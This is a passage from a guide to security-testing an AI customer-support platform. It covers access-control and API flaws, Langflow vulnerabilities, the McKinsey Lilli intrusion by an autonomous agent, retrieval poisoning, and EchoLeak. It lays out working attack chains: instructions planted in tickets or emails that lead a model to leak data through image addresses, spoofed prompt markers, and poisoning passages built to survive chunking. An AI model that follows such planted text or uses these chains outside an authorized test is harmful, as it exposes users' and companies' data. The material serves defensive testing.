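ATLAS changes even faster. It moved to monthly releases this year, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). OWASP's verification standard for AI, *AISVS*, has numbered requirements to test against and recommends that writers include the version in every identifier. Testers would do well to give the version whenever they cite any of the guides, and to give the date they read the AI Exchange.

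Risk rankings are a poor basis for dividing up tester-days. Prompt injection is still first in the 2026 list, although Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports few incidents. Careless handling of the model's output comes tenth, yet the example platform puts that output straight into a web page. Testers could sensibly take procedures from the AI Exchange, check them against the Testing Guide and the MCP list for omissions, and use ATLAS to name techniques in the report. They can skip the Testing Guide's tests for toxic output and hallucinations because the company has accepted rude and inaccurate replies.

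### Preparing accounts, canaries and logs

The scope provides two accounts at each shop, and one of each pair should have a supervisor's rights, for example to approve larger refunds. A tester can then compare the two shops' workers to test the separation of tenants, and shop A's worker with its supervisor to test the limits on privilege. If shop A's worker can do something reserved for shop B's supervisor, the system has failed to enforce tenant separation, privilege limits or both, and the testers need the simpler comparisons to find out which.

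Each planted item has its own canary, so a leaked canary shows which item it came from. A model may drop the canary's random string when it paraphrases a passage, so it helps to also plant an invented fact, such as a 43-day delivery time for a product that doesn't exist. Before searching for shop B's canary from a shop A account, the tester should check that a shop B account can retrieve it. Otherwise, not finding it from shop A may only mean that the platform never indexed the document.

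The logs should link every step of a request under one identifier: the login, the retrieved chunks with their tenant labels, the full prompt, the model's output, and each tool call with its result. If shop B's canary doesn't appear in the answer and there is no record of retrieval, the tester can't tell whether the filter worked or the model received the chunk and happened to leave the canary out.

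Testers also need to freeze the system they are testing and record the exact model version, its sampling settings, the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the application code and a snapshot of the index. They can't freeze the provider's side, but they can repeat a few fixed requests every morning and compare the results to detect changes there. If the company fixes a weakness during testing, the testers note the time and repeat the affected tests.

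### Running the platform without an attack

OWASP AI Exchange recommends first confirming that controls work under normal conditions, because otherwise testers can't tell whether an attack defeated a control or the control never worked. Conversely, if the stand-in email server silently drops every message, every attempt to email a canary will look as if a control blocked it. So the baseline starts with actions that should succeed: a worker reads a ticket from the right shop, a supervisor makes a large refund, and an ordinary email arrives in the testers' mailbox.

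The testers next try requests that should fail, such as a worker at shop A openly asking for one of shop B's tickets. The assistant may decline without the model ever calling ticket search, in which case the run hasn't tested whether the server checks the shop number. If the log shows this, the testers should record the check as not exercised and plan to send the call to the server themselves.

Part of the work is running 50 harmless tickets through the assistant and counting the emails and refunds that nobody requested. If two of those runs (4%) produce an unrequested email, and an attack also produces one in 4% of runs, there is no evidence that the attack had any effect.

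### The coverage matrix

A coverage matrix has the components as rows and the attackers' goals as columns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a new draft of NIST's taxonomy, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goal, which is useful for spotting a missing column. The column headings should still come from the test's own objective, because "read the other shop's data" is more useful to the company than "privacy breach".

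OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to define minimum coverage in advance, including depth and the number of attacks. In the example, "tested" means that the testers ran every planned test for that cell, with a working baseline and complete logs, whether or not the component passed. "Partly tested" means that they ran only some of those tests, lacked a working baseline or kept incomplete logs. At the end of the 20 days, the matrix might look like this.

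| Component | Read the other shop's data | Cause an unrequested refund or email | Plant text that affects later answers | Disrupt the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web application and API | Tested | Tested | Tested | Untested |
| Public ticket form | Tested | Tested | Tested | Untested |
| Document intake and vector store | Tested | Partly tested | Partly tested | Untested |
| Agent and its prompt | Partly tested | Partly tested | Partly tested | Untested |
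| Company's MCP server | Tested | Tested | Tested | Untested |
| Stand-in for the email server | Tested | Tested | Tested | Untested |
| Supplier's real email server | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Model provider's and cloud host's systems | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

Each "partly tested" entry needs a note on what was left untested. Here, document intake accepts PDFs, web pages and spreadsheets, but the testers planted instructions only in PDFs and web pages. They also planned to attack the agent in English and German, but ran out of time before the German attacks.

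Every cell in a row can be marked "tested" even when the testing was shallow. In a case study from CTID, MITRE's research centre for threat-informed defence, mapping 144 detection rules for Windows to attack techniques did not show how deep or good the coverage was. The matrix should therefore link each cell to its tests and the number of runs.

The report should list each untested cell with the reason it wasn't tested and the name of someone who can arrange the test. Testing firms have some reason to leave these cells out, since a page of gaps makes it look as if they did little in 20 days. But a reader who sees no finding against the supplier's email server will probably assume that someone checked it. That server handles every email the assistant sends, and an attacker isn't bound by the scope of the test. Once the gap is in the report, the company can ask the supplier for its latest test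 results or for consent to a test. OWASP AI Exchange treats coverage gaps as findings in their own right. Untested cells don't need a severity rating, because nobody has found a weakness there.

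## Testing the web application and API around the model

The next four tester-days go to the web application and API. Most of these tests don't involve the model. The tester sends a request that the server should refuse and checks the response.

### Login, tokens and forgotten routes

Testers start by listing every endpoint, an address at which the API accepts one kind of request. They use every feature of the website while recording the browser's traffic, then add any endpoints that appear only in the API documentation, the page's JavaScript or the source code. Undocumented endpoints are often old or internal, and developers may have forgotten to protect them.

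For each endpoint, the testers take a request that works and repeat it with no token, with an expired token, with a token from a session the worker has ended, and, where the function requires a supervisor's token, with an ordinary worker's. If any of these requests succeeds, access control has failed. The testers also edit the shop number inside a token. The server signs its tokens, so it should reject any whose contents no longer match the signature.

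Some functions can be reached by more than one route, and a check on one route may be missing from another. IBM's *Langflow is vulnerable to remote code execution due to authorization policy bypass* describes such a case in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents and workflows. One setting restricted custom code to administrators. The endpoint meant for custom code enforced this restriction, but the endpoint for building a workflow accepted the same code from any logged-in user. On the example platform, testers should look for every route to a refund, not just the button on the ticket page.

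### The Langflow flaws of October 2026

IBM, which handles vulnerability reports for Langflow, disclosed in *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (July 2026) that one Langflow endpoint gave a superuser token, valid for 365 days, to anyone who could reach it over the network. The cause was automatic login, a convenience for developers that was on by default.

The repair was incomplete. IBM published another bulletin on October 28, covering four flaws in every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), IBM scored two of them 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and neither requires an account. CVE-2026-93680 lets an attacker bypass the login, and CVE-2026-110186 lets an attacker run code on the server. Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, explains how the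 two fit together:

1. An anonymous request to the automatic login endpoint returns a superuser session. Earlier fixes had shortened the token's life, but Langflow still issued one to anybody.
2. With that session, the attacker reaches the MCP endpoints and lists the tools for writing and running workflows.
3. The attacker creates a workflow that contains a custom piece of Python code.
4. Langflow runs the code on the server, with all the privileges of its own process.

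IBM more briefly describes the code execution as "exploitable through model context protocol tool enumeration". The Hacker News notes that IBM doesn't say in its bulletin whether servers with automatic login turned off are vulnerable. A public module for Metasploit, a toolkit of exploits, lists a server's tools without credentials but runs no code, and its author tested it with automatic login on. A tester who finds version 1.12.8 with automatic login off should therefore record a candidate finding (a suspected weakness) and still recommend the upgrade.

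Langflow released versions 1.12.8 and 1.13.0 on the same day, but only 1.13.0 fixes the four flaws. It also turns automatic login off by default. According to *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability*, servers running 1.10.1 or earlier could still accept the default superuser name and password after automatic login was turned off by hand, so a tester checking this repair should try those credentials as well as read the setting. On December 3, Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026) listed another access-control flaw, which affects 1.13.0 and is fixed in 1.13.1.

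An attacker who controls such a server may also get the keys stored on it. In *Langflow*, Cornelißen (2026) advises anyone whose server was exposed to the internet to treat its keys for model providers and databases as compromised and replace them. The Stack reports that the scanning company Censys counted about 7,000 exposed Langflow servers.

### Worked example: reading the other shop's conversation

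Suppose the example platform checks who owns a conversation before displaying it, but a newer "export as PDF" endpoint lacks the check. A tester logs in as a worker at shop B and starts conversation 5832, which contains a canary. A second tester, logged in at shop A, then sends two export requests.

| | Control request | Test request |
|---|---|---|
| Account and token | Worker at shop A | The same worker and token |
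| Conversation number | 5817, the worker's own | 5832, shop B's |
| Expected response | The PDF | "Not found", with no content |
| Actual response | The PDF | A PDF containing shop B's canary |

The requests differ only in the conversation number, so only that number can explain a difference in the results. The control request confirms that exporting works and that the token is valid. "Not found" is a better refusal than "forbidden" because "forbidden" confirms that conversation 5832 exists. The server should respond the same way to a number that has never existed.

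The testers keep both requests and responses with their times, the server's log entries, the application's version, and proof that conversation 5832 belongs to shop B. They black out the tokens. They shouldn't try other numbers to count the exposed conversations, because the code already shows that the check is missing for all of them.

OWASP calls this flaw broken object-level authorization, and D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that older reports call it an insecure direct object reference. The same test works for files and saved prompts, and testers should repeat it with requests that change or delete them. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langflow-Base package* describes a version of Langflow in which any logged-in user could read, change or delete any other user's workflow, including the API keys inside it. Write access carries an additional danger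 on an AI platform, because anyone who can add a message to another user's conversation can put instructions in the prompt that the model receives next.

Developers sometimes respond by replacing the numbers with long random identifiers. These are hard to guess, but they leak through shared links, logs and other endpoints. In another Langflow flaw that IBM disclosed, a public endpoint revealed the identifier of a workflow's owner. An anonymous visitor could use it to read the owner's chats in the public playground and insert messages. The fix for the export endpoint is to check that the conversation belongs to the logged-in worker.

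### Database injection and the Lilli intrusion

The consulting firm McKinsey built Lilli, an internal assistant, for its more than 43,000 employees. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, by the security startup CodeWall, describes how the company pointed an autonomous AI agent that had no login at Lilli in February 2026.

The agent found public API documentation for more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which required no login. One of the 22 saved users' searches to a database. Requests to it were in JSON, which pairs each field name with a value. The endpoint passed the values to the database as parameters, the standard defence against SQL injection, but pasted the field names directly into the SQL command. The database's error messages repeated those names, and in 15 attempts the agent worked out the structure of the query and retrieved production data. It then exploited a missing ownership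 check to read individual employees' search histories.

CodeWall reported gaining full read and write access within two hours, and its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the work used $20 of tokens. The startup said it could access 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. It emailed McKinsey on March 1 and says McKinsey closed all the open endpoints the next day.

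McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. An investigation supported by an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data.

McKinsey confirmed the weakness, but how much data it exposed is less certain. The security analyst Edward Kiledjian, in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), objects that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof and didn't separate the data it could reach from the data it accessed or copied. SmarterX relays a *Financial Times* report in which a source close to McKinsey said that only the names of the files were accessible. McKinsey's statement covers only client data and doesn't mention the employees' search histories that CodeWall says its agent read. A report on the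 export flaw above should avoid this confusion by stating that the flaw exposes every conversation and that the testers opened one, which they had written themselves.

Whether CodeWall had permission for the test is also disputed. Price told The Stack that CodeWall considered McKinsey's disclosure policy explicit permission. DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey’s AI platform in two hours* (2026) places the test within McKinsey's disclosure programme, but Kiledjian found no confirmation that the programme covered Lilli's production systems. Commissioned testers shouldn't rely on a policy that may not name their target.

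To check the example platform for the same flaw, a tester changes one field name in a request that saves data, first to an unknown word and then to one containing a character with a special meaning in SQL. The platform fails if the altered name appears inside a command in the database's log. An error message that repeats the name is a strong clue. Parameterized queries can't protect column names, as D'Angelo points out, so the application has to check each name against a fixed list. Fields that set the sort order need the same test.

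Lilli's system prompts were in the database that the agent could write to. CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten them with a single command, changing the assistant's answers for every employee without any new code. It also says such a change "leaves no log trail", which Kiledjian considers too absolute because some organisations log database changes. The company behind the example platform can test for this weakness on the copy. A tester uses the web application's database account to try to add a harmless canary phrase to the system prompt. If the change succeeds, the tester checks whether the phrase appears in answers at both shops and whether anyone receives an alert. The web application only needs to read the prompts, so its account shouldn't have permission to change them.

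### Links, uploads and provider keys

Suppose staff can add a product page to the index by entering its address. The company's server, which can reach internal systems that staff browsers can't, then fetches that address. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server fetch an address of their choosing.

The tester first enters the address of a web server that the testers control, to confirm that the platform fetches it and to see what information it sends with the request. Next, the company puts a page with a canary on the copy's internal network, and the tester enters that page's address. The platform fails if the page's log records a visit, even if the platform displays nothing. The tester then tries an outside address that redirects to the internal page, because some filters check only the first address. In the cloud, the worst target is often the metadata service,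 an internal address from which a virtual machine can obtain temporary credentials, and it is safer to test with a stand-in than with the real service.

Any setting that holds an address needs testing for server-side request forgery (SSRF). IBM disclosed that logged-in Langflow users could choose the model provider's address, and that requests to it skipped the SSRF check Langflow applied to its other connections.

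For uploads, testers try an oversized file, a file whose contents don't match its extension, and a name that points to a different folder. They also upload a web page containing a harmless script and see whether the browser runs it when a colleague opens the file. Then they try to download shop B's file from shop A. (The programs that extract text from uploaded documents belong with the retrieval tests.)

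Downloads can be just as dangerous. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) describes how Langflow's profile picture endpoint returned any file the application could open, without requiring a login. One such file held the key that signs login tokens, so an attacker could have forged valid tokens. CrowdSec saw matching requests from 275 addresses between August 19 and 31. It tells operators to replace the key as well as upgrade, because upgrading doesn't invalidate a stolen key.

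The model provider's API key should never reach the browser, because the company's own server makes the calls to the model. Testers look for the key in the page's JavaScript, API responses, error messages, logs and old versions of the source code. If they find something that looks like a key, they send the company its last few characters and ask whether it is active, rather than trying the key themselves.

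### Limits on spending and volume

At the prices assumed in the rules of engagement, each question to the example agent costs about 15 cents. A script that sent one question per second from a single worker's account would cost the company $12,960 a day. An email alert to the finance team wouldn't cap this spending, so the script would spend $6,480 if nobody read the email for 12 hours.

Denial of service is out of scope, so the testers don't send a flood of requests. The company instead lowers the limit on the copy to, say, 20 questions an hour, and a tester sends 21. The test fails if the model's log shows that the last question reached the model, whatever the browser displayed. Several variations often get past a limit that works in the simple case:

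- The tester sends the last ten questions at once. A server that checks the count before updating it may let too many through.
- The tester closes the browser halfway through an answer. The model may continue generating while the limit ignores the unfinished question.
- The tester uses a "try again" button or calls the API directly, in case the limit applies only to the main page.
- The tester pastes in a very long text, which can make one question cost as much as fifty.
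- A planted ticket asks the agent to repeat its search endlessly. The application should stop it after a fixed number of steps.

The testers then use up shop A's allowance and check that shop B still gets answers. If the platform summarises new tickets automatically, the public form needs its own limit, because someone without an account can spend the company's money by submitting tickets. These tests don't establish whether the platform would survive a real flood of requests, so the service disruption column in the coverage matrix stays "untested".

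### Treating the model's output as untrusted

Every program that receives the model's output, not only the MCP host, should treat it as untrusted input. In a browser, the output might contain a script that runs with the worker's login. In a database query, it can cause SQL injection, so testers should repeat the injection tests on the search terms that the model passes to ticket search. The Hacker News reports that the third flaw in IBM's October bulletin let someone with a low-privileged account make Langflow's built-in assistant generate or submit code that ran operating system commands on the server.

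Data can also leave through an image. The example assistant writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation that the web application converts to HTML, the language of web pages. Markdown can include an image by giving its address. The test goes like this:

1. The tester puts a canary in a ticket from an invented customer of shop A.
2. Posing as another customer, the tester submits a ticket through the web form. Its text asks the assistant to find the first customer's ticket and end its answer with an image. The image's address is on a web server that the testers control, with the canary added to the end of the address.
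3. A colleague with a worker's account asks the assistant to summarise the new tickets.
4. The model reads both tickets and writes a normal summary, followed by the Markdown for the image.
5. The web application converts the Markdown to HTML and sends the page to the browser.
6. The browser requests the image automatically. The canary is part of the address, so it arrives in the log of the testers' server, and the platform has failed.

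The worker doesn't click anything and may see only a broken image. Requiring approval for emails wouldn't help, because the attack doesn't use the email tool. If the attack used an ordinary link instead of an image, the worker would have to click it, unless the platform fetches links to display previews.

The sixth step provides the evidence. OWASP AI Exchange notes that checking for downstream effects usually works better than scanning the model's output. For example, a reply that contains the image's address proves little if the web application removes that address before the page loads.

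The last two steps are worth testing without the model first. On the copy, the testers replace the model with a small program that always returns the same answer, including an image address with a canary. This makes the result repeatable and shows whether the web application would leak data if an attacker got the model to return such an answer. The same program can return a harmless script that changes the page's title, and the links, HTML and code blocks that OWASP AI Exchange also recommends testing. Measuring how often a real ticket makes the model return such output is a separate test.

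The fix belongs in the web application, which can remove scripts and external images from answers. A content security policy, which lists the addresses the browser may load content from, provides a second barrier. Some developers have their own server fetch the images instead. This hides the worker's browser from the attacker, but the server still requests the address containing the stolen data.

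### What scanners find and miss

Scanners are good at finding known flaws in known products. Nuclei, an open-source scanner, gained a check for the profile-picture flaw on July 13, more than five weeks before CrowdSec first observed an attempt to exploit it. Scanning the example platform takes little of the testers' time, so they should do it on the first day.

| Area | What a scanner usually finds | What it usually misses |
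|---|---|---|
| Login | Default passwords, pages open to anyone | A second route that lacks a check |
| Other users' data | Little, unless testers give it two accounts and the expected results | Which shop owns a conversation |
| Database injection | Unsafe handling of ordinary values | Unsafe field names |
| SSRF | Addresses fetched immediately | Fetches that happen later or only after a redirect |
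| Keys | Strings in a familiar format | Keys visible only to certain users |
| Model output | Scripts that a page repeats directly | Images that appear only after the model reads a ticket |
| Spending | A missing limit on a simple request | Limits that fail for parallel or unfinished questions |

Lilli is an example of the third row. CodeWall ran ZAP, a widely used open-source scanner, against the platform, and ZAP didn't find the injection. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration tests had also missed it for more than two years. CodeWall sells AI-driven testing, so it benefits from this comparison, and it doesn't say how it configured ZAP. But the result is plausible, because most tools put their test characters in values, not field names.

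An AI agent that reads error messages and adjusts its next request can find flaws that a scanner with a fixed list of patterns won't. But like the scanner, it can't tell that conversation 5832 belongs to another shop unless someone has planted a canary there and told the agent what it means.

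## Testing the retrieval pipeline

During the three days on the retrieval pipeline, testers check whether an attacker can get past the tenant filter and read the other shop's chunks, or can add text that later influences other people's answers.

### The five layers

The OWASP AI Exchange's five layers cover a document's path from upload to answer. Ingestion includes extracting text from each file, and indexing includes storing the tenant label with each chunk.

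| Layer | Test | Expected result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Upload a page with a canary in text that browsers don't display | The platform drops the hidden text or shows it to staff | The canary is in the index, but the staff preview doesn't show it |
| Indexing | Upload a shop A document in every accepted format and read the stored labels | Every chunk has shop A's label | A chunk has no label or the wrong one |
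| Retrieval | Search for shop A's canary with a shop B login | No shop A chunks | Any shop A chunk in the results, whatever the assistant answers |
| Prompt assembly | Ask a question that retrieves a planted document, then read the logged prompt | The platform marks the chunk as outside text | Some of the chunk appears outside the markers |
| Output | Ask the assistant about the planted document | The answer ignores the planted instruction | The answer follows it |

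Shop staff upload files from manufacturers and customers, so the programs that extract text from PDFs, spreadsheets and scans have to handle malicious files safely. Testers upload a damaged file and one that refers to an image on their own web server. The platform should reject or process each file without delaying other uploads, and should never contact the testers' server. Hidden text is easy to miss, and *RAG Security Analysis* (El Rif and Zgheib, 2026), a student project, found that its web scraper extracted invisible text from a test page along with the visible text.

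For prompt assembly, Microsoft (2025) describes Spotlighting. The application puts random markers around outside text, inserts a special character between its words, or encodes it, and uses the system prompt to tell the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. To test markers, the tester plants a document containing a copy of the platform's own end marker. If the platform always uses the same marker and doesn't remove the copy, the rest of the document looks as if it came from the developer. Microsoft classes Spotlighting as a probabilistic defence, which makes an attack less likely but doesn't rule it out, so correct markers don't prove that the model will ignore instructions between them.

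### Searching the index without the model

Testers should search the index directly, using different users' and tenants' credentials, before they ask the assistant anything. OWASP AI Exchange recommends comparing the results with the permissions in the system the documents came from.

The example platform's vector store has only one account, which belongs to the application. So the testers call the search function behind the API with each worker's token and read the chunks it returns. They also query the vector store from the application's account with no filter, which will probably return both shops' chunks. This means that every piece of code that searches the index has to add the filter correctly, though it isn't a leak in itself. The testers then look through the source code for every feature that searches the index, such as the chat, the ticket summaries and the "show source" link under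 each answer.

Suppose a worker at shop B asks about refund limits, the search returns a shop A policy, and the model replies that it can't discuss other shops' policies. The platform has still failed the test because, as OWASP AI Exchange points out, the data has already left the trust boundary. The company has sent the policy to the model provider and probably written it to several logs. If the chunk stays in the conversation, the worker can keep rephrasing the question until the model reveals the policy. An agent might also copy the text into a tool call. The model's refusal depends partly on chance, whereas a correct filter would have kept the policy out of the model's context every time.

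### 200 requests for shop A's documents

The testers upload 50 invented documents to shop A, each about a different product and with its own canary. A tester logged in at shop B then asks for each document in four ways, making 200 requests, none of which go to the model. A request fails the test if it returns any chunk of a shop A document.

| Request from shop B | Check that should stop it | Stopped | Returned shop A's text |
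|---|---|---|---|
| Search with shop A's number in the shop field | The API compares the number with the login | 50 | 0 |
| Request for a chunk by its identifier, through "show source" | The API checks who owns the chunk | 50 | 0 |
| Ordinary question | The search filters by tenant label | 46 | 4 |
| Ordinary question that a worker at shop A asked a minute earlier | The cache matches the shop as well as the question | 0 | 50 |
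| Total | | 146 | 54 |

The cache stores search results under the question alone, so if shop B asks a question that shop A has already asked, it receives shop A's results. One missing condition in the code explains all 50 failures in that row.

The four failures in the row above have a different cause. The filter worked, but the spreadsheet importer had labelled four of shop A's chunks as shop B's. This was already visible in the baseline run, where four of the documents didn't come up when a worker at shop A asked the same 50 questions. The testers empty the cache after the baseline run because otherwise shop B's ordinary questions would get shop A's cached results, and the cache fault would hide the labelling fault. To fix the labelling, the company has to correct the importer and relabel the chunks already stored.

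The overall failure rate of 27% is a poor measure of the risk from real attackers, because it depends on how many requests the testers chose to send by each route. The report should give the rows separately. The cache route works only if someone at shop A has recently asked the same question, but an attacker could easily guess a question like "what is our refund limit?"

Suppose the testers put the same 54 requests to the assistant, and the model repeats shop A's text in nine answers. If they had read only the answers, they would have counted nine leaks in 200, and the company might have tightened the system prompt while the cache and the importer kept putting shop A's text into shop B's prompts.

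### Planting documents through the real intake

The tester also checks whether text from an untrusted source can influence answers. The tester uploads a test document by the route an attacker would use, so that it passes through the same text extraction, chunking and filters as any other document. OWASP AI Exchange advises confirming that the search retrieves the document before testing whether the model acts on it.

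Suppose the testers plant 20 product pages, each containing a harmless instruction to add a certain phrase to the answer. The platform accepts all 20, but two are scans from which it extracts no text. Ordinary questions retrieve nine of the remaining 18, and the model follows the instructions in three. Someone who read only the answers might conclude that the model had resisted 17 attacks, although only nine reached it. If the company later changes its search settings so that all 18 pages are retrieved, the number of successful attacks could double without any change in the model.

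Pasting the instruction straight into the prompt is quicker but doesn't test whether an attacker could get the text there. Several of El Rif and Zgheib's experiments have a similar limit because the researchers wrote chunks directly into the vector store. In one, they replaced a real chunk with a defamatory one, and the model repeated the new text without any warning. This is good evidence of what someone with write access to the store could do, but a manufacturer whose product text ends up on the example platform doesn't have that access.

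If the tester who wrote a planted page also writes the test question for it, the two will probably match too well. It is better for a colleague who hasn't seen the planted pages to write 50 questions that shop staff might ask. OWASP AI Exchange also suggests planting some documents that should rank low, because a system that reorders its results may pick them up unexpectedly.

### Corpus poisoning

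In corpus poisoning, an attacker adds or edits documents so that the system gives the answers the attacker wants. The planted text doesn't need to contain an instruction. It could be a claim on a manufacturer's page that a kettle has a ten-year guarantee when the shop offers two years. A filter that looks for prompt injection would not detect this.

Earlier attacks such as PoisonedRAG look very effective in research on simple pipelines, which store whole documents and search them once. Real platforms cut documents into chunks, and many use a reranker, a second model that reorders the search results by how well each one answers the question. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li et al., 2026) tested PoisonedRAG and two other earlier attacks on three question sets and six language models. The attacks produced the attacker's answer 84–96% of the time without chunking or reranking, but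 only 12–37% of the time with both. Chunking had split the planted text into pieces that no longer answered the question well.

Nie and colleagues then wrote an attack in which each passage makes sense alone. It succeeded 89–96% of the time on the full pipeline, and about 70–86% of the time with very short chunks of 128 characters. Four published defences reduced the success rate only to 65–86%. The attackers didn't know the chunk size, but in the main setting they had open models similar to the ones they were attacking.

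A tester learns little from planting one long document and seeing it fail. The next step is to rewrite it as short, self-contained passages and try again. The exact rates probably won't carry over to the example platform, since several of the six language models are now old. But the model that writes the answer doesn't affect whether planted text survives chunking and reranking.

Testers also need to decide what counts as a successful attack. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, took 100 questions from each of two public datasets and recorded four answers to each: with and without planted passages, and with and without a defence. On one dataset, with one planted passage per question and no defence, 60 answers contained the attacker's chosen text. When a language model judged whether each answer endorsed that text, the count fell to 35. Some answers mentioned the false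 claim but questioned or rejected it.

The choice changed the verdict on a defence called TrustRAG. A search for the attacker's text found 60 such answers both with and without TrustRAG, so the defence seemed useless. The judge counted 11 with it and 35 without it. Another defence, a prompt that warned the model about unreliable evidence, made matters worse and raised the number of endorsements to 61. (The judge was unsure about nine of the undefended answers and ten of the TrustRAG ones, so the smaller figures are slightly uncertain.)

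The number of planted passages can matter even more. One detector caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when the attacker had planted a single passage, but none when all five retrieved passages were planted. The detector looks for passages whose search scores stand out from the others, and none did when all five came from the attacker. A test on the example platform should therefore try one, three and five planted pages per question.

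*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) separates the effect of poisoning on search from its effect on the model, and notes that a planted document can push genuine evidence out of the results. For each question, the testers therefore record whether the shop's real guarantee policy is still among the retrieved chunks. If it isn't, even a careful model has only the false version to work from. They also keep the live platform's search settings, because *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) reports that the number of chunks retrieved, their size and their overlap can affect the result. For instance, overlapping chunks can store the same planted sentence twice.

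### Forged sources and dates

Many platforms store a source, an author and a date with each chunk, and use them to rank results or to tell the model which document is newer. An attacker who can set these fields may not need persuasive text to influence the model's answer.

The testers upload two return policies to shop A that differ only in the return period, 14 days or 30. They give the 30-day version an "official policy" label and a recent date, and the 14-day version an old date and no label. They ask about returns 20 times, then swap the label and dates and ask 20 more times. If the answer is 30 days in 18 of the first 20 runs and 14 days in 17 of the second 20, the label and date determine the answer. Without the swap, the testers couldn't rule out that the model tends to answer 30 days regardless of the label and date.

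The platform may be right to prefer recent official policies, but letting the uploader decide what counts as recent or official is a failure. Anyone can edit the author and date inside a PDF, so the platform should take the source from the uploader's login and the date from its own clock.

An attacker can also write claims of authority into a document. El Rif and Zgheib planted chunks presented as verified LinkedIn or Wikipedia entries, which falsely said that a person had co-founded OpenAI or invented the Transformer, the design behind most language models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the claims with phrases such as "according to available information". The project used two personal websites and one since-replaced model, and it gives no success rate, so it is weak evidence of how often this works. The test is still worth including because it takes little work. The tester can add a sentence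 to one of the two policies saying that it has official approval, then check whether the answers change.

### Recovering text from embeddings

A stolen copy of the vector store might reveal documents even if it contains only embeddings, because an embedding preserves much of a chunk's meaning. OWASP AI Exchange recommends giving testers direct read access to the store, to simulate a stolen backup or database password, and having them try to reconstruct the text from the embeddings.

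The first step is to check whether the store also keeps the chunks as plain text. Many do, and an attacker can then read the text without reconstructing it from the embeddings. El Rif and Zgheib read the raw embeddings from their database and listed every chunk's source without a password. They call reading the embeddings "embedding inversion", but they recovered no text from them. Their finding is still serious, because anyone who could reach the database could read what it stored.

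For a proper test, the company hands over the embeddings of 100 planted chunks without the text. A tester who hasn't seen the documents runs a program trained to turn embeddings back into text. A colleague then compares the output with the originals and counts how many names, amounts and invented facts the program recovered. Exact wording matters less, since a paraphrase that contains a customer's name and address is also a leak.

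An attacker can also recover text by guessing it, because the same embedding model gives practically the same list of numbers each time it receives the same text. If both shops use the platform's standard refund policy and only the limit differs, someone at shop B who obtained shop A's embeddings could embed the policy with every whole-dollar limit from $1 to $1,000 and see which version matches. This takes 1,000 cheap calls to the embedding model and no special software.

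If either method recovers a planted fact, the company should protect embeddings as strictly as the documents themselves, including in backups. Failing to recover anything is less conclusive, because a better program may later succeed with the same stolen copy.

### Deleted and restricted documents

Documents that a shop deletes may remain in the index or the retrieval cache, as leftover test documents can. A chunk may also keep its old text after the shop corrects a document, or its old permissions after the shop restricts the document to supervisors, so OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing those changes too.

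On the example platform, the testers begin with three documents that any worker at shop A can read, each with its own canary. They ask a question about each one to confirm that the search finds it and to fill the cache. Then they delete the first document, change a figure in the second, and restrict the third to supervisors. They search again with an ordinary worker's login after one minute, one hour and one day. The company has to say beforehand how quickly changes should take effect. If it promises 15 minutes, an old chunk in the results is a failure after an hour but not after a minute.

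| Change | Expected result after 15 minutes | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Neither a search nor a repeated question finds the canary | The index or the cache still returns it |
| Correction | Only the new figure comes up | Both figures come up, or only the old one |
| Restriction | A supervisor finds the document and a worker doesn't | The worker still finds it |

When a document is shortened, text from the old version can remain searchable. For example, if the platform numbers each document's chunks and an edit shortens a policy from 12 chunks to nine, the importer may overwrite chunks one to nine and leave the last three old chunks in place. A tester who changes only the first paragraph would miss this, because that change would appear correctly. The test should remove the document's last page and then search for text from that page.

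Restrictions need a second search by a supervisor, in case the platform has deleted the document from the index by mistake.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented attack on a retrieval pipeline is EchoLeak, also known as CVE-2025-32711, which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and Teams chats. Outsiders can't use it, but anyone can send an employee an email. Researchers at Aim Security, a startup, spent about three months working out how Copilot functions, as Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports. In January 2025 they told Microsoft that a single email could steal data from it. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the researchers' own account:

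1. The attacker sends a long email with sections on many workplace topics, such as leave and training new staff. Each section contains the same instructions, worded as if for the human reader. A Microsoft classifier that should block prompt injection lets it through, because the email never mentions AI.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about one of those topics. Because the email covers so many subjects, one of its chunks is likely to match, and the search puts it in the prompt next to internal documents.
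3. The instructions tell the model to take the most sensitive information in the prompt and put it in the address of an image. They also tell it not to mention the email.
4. Copilot normally removes outside links and images from its answers. The attack uses a less common Markdown notation that the filter doesn't recognise.
5. The browser is only allowed to load images from approved addresses. One of these belongs to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches any address given to it, so the request goes through Microsoft's own server and delivers the data to the attacker.

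The researchers first tried a SharePoint address for the last step, but the employee had to accept an invitation. The Teams service didn't require this, which made the attack "zero-click", although the employee still has to ask Copilot something. Goldman says Copilot scans emails in the background, whereas Ravia says a question triggers the retrieval. Ravia's account is more likely to be right, and it explains why the researchers covered so many topics.

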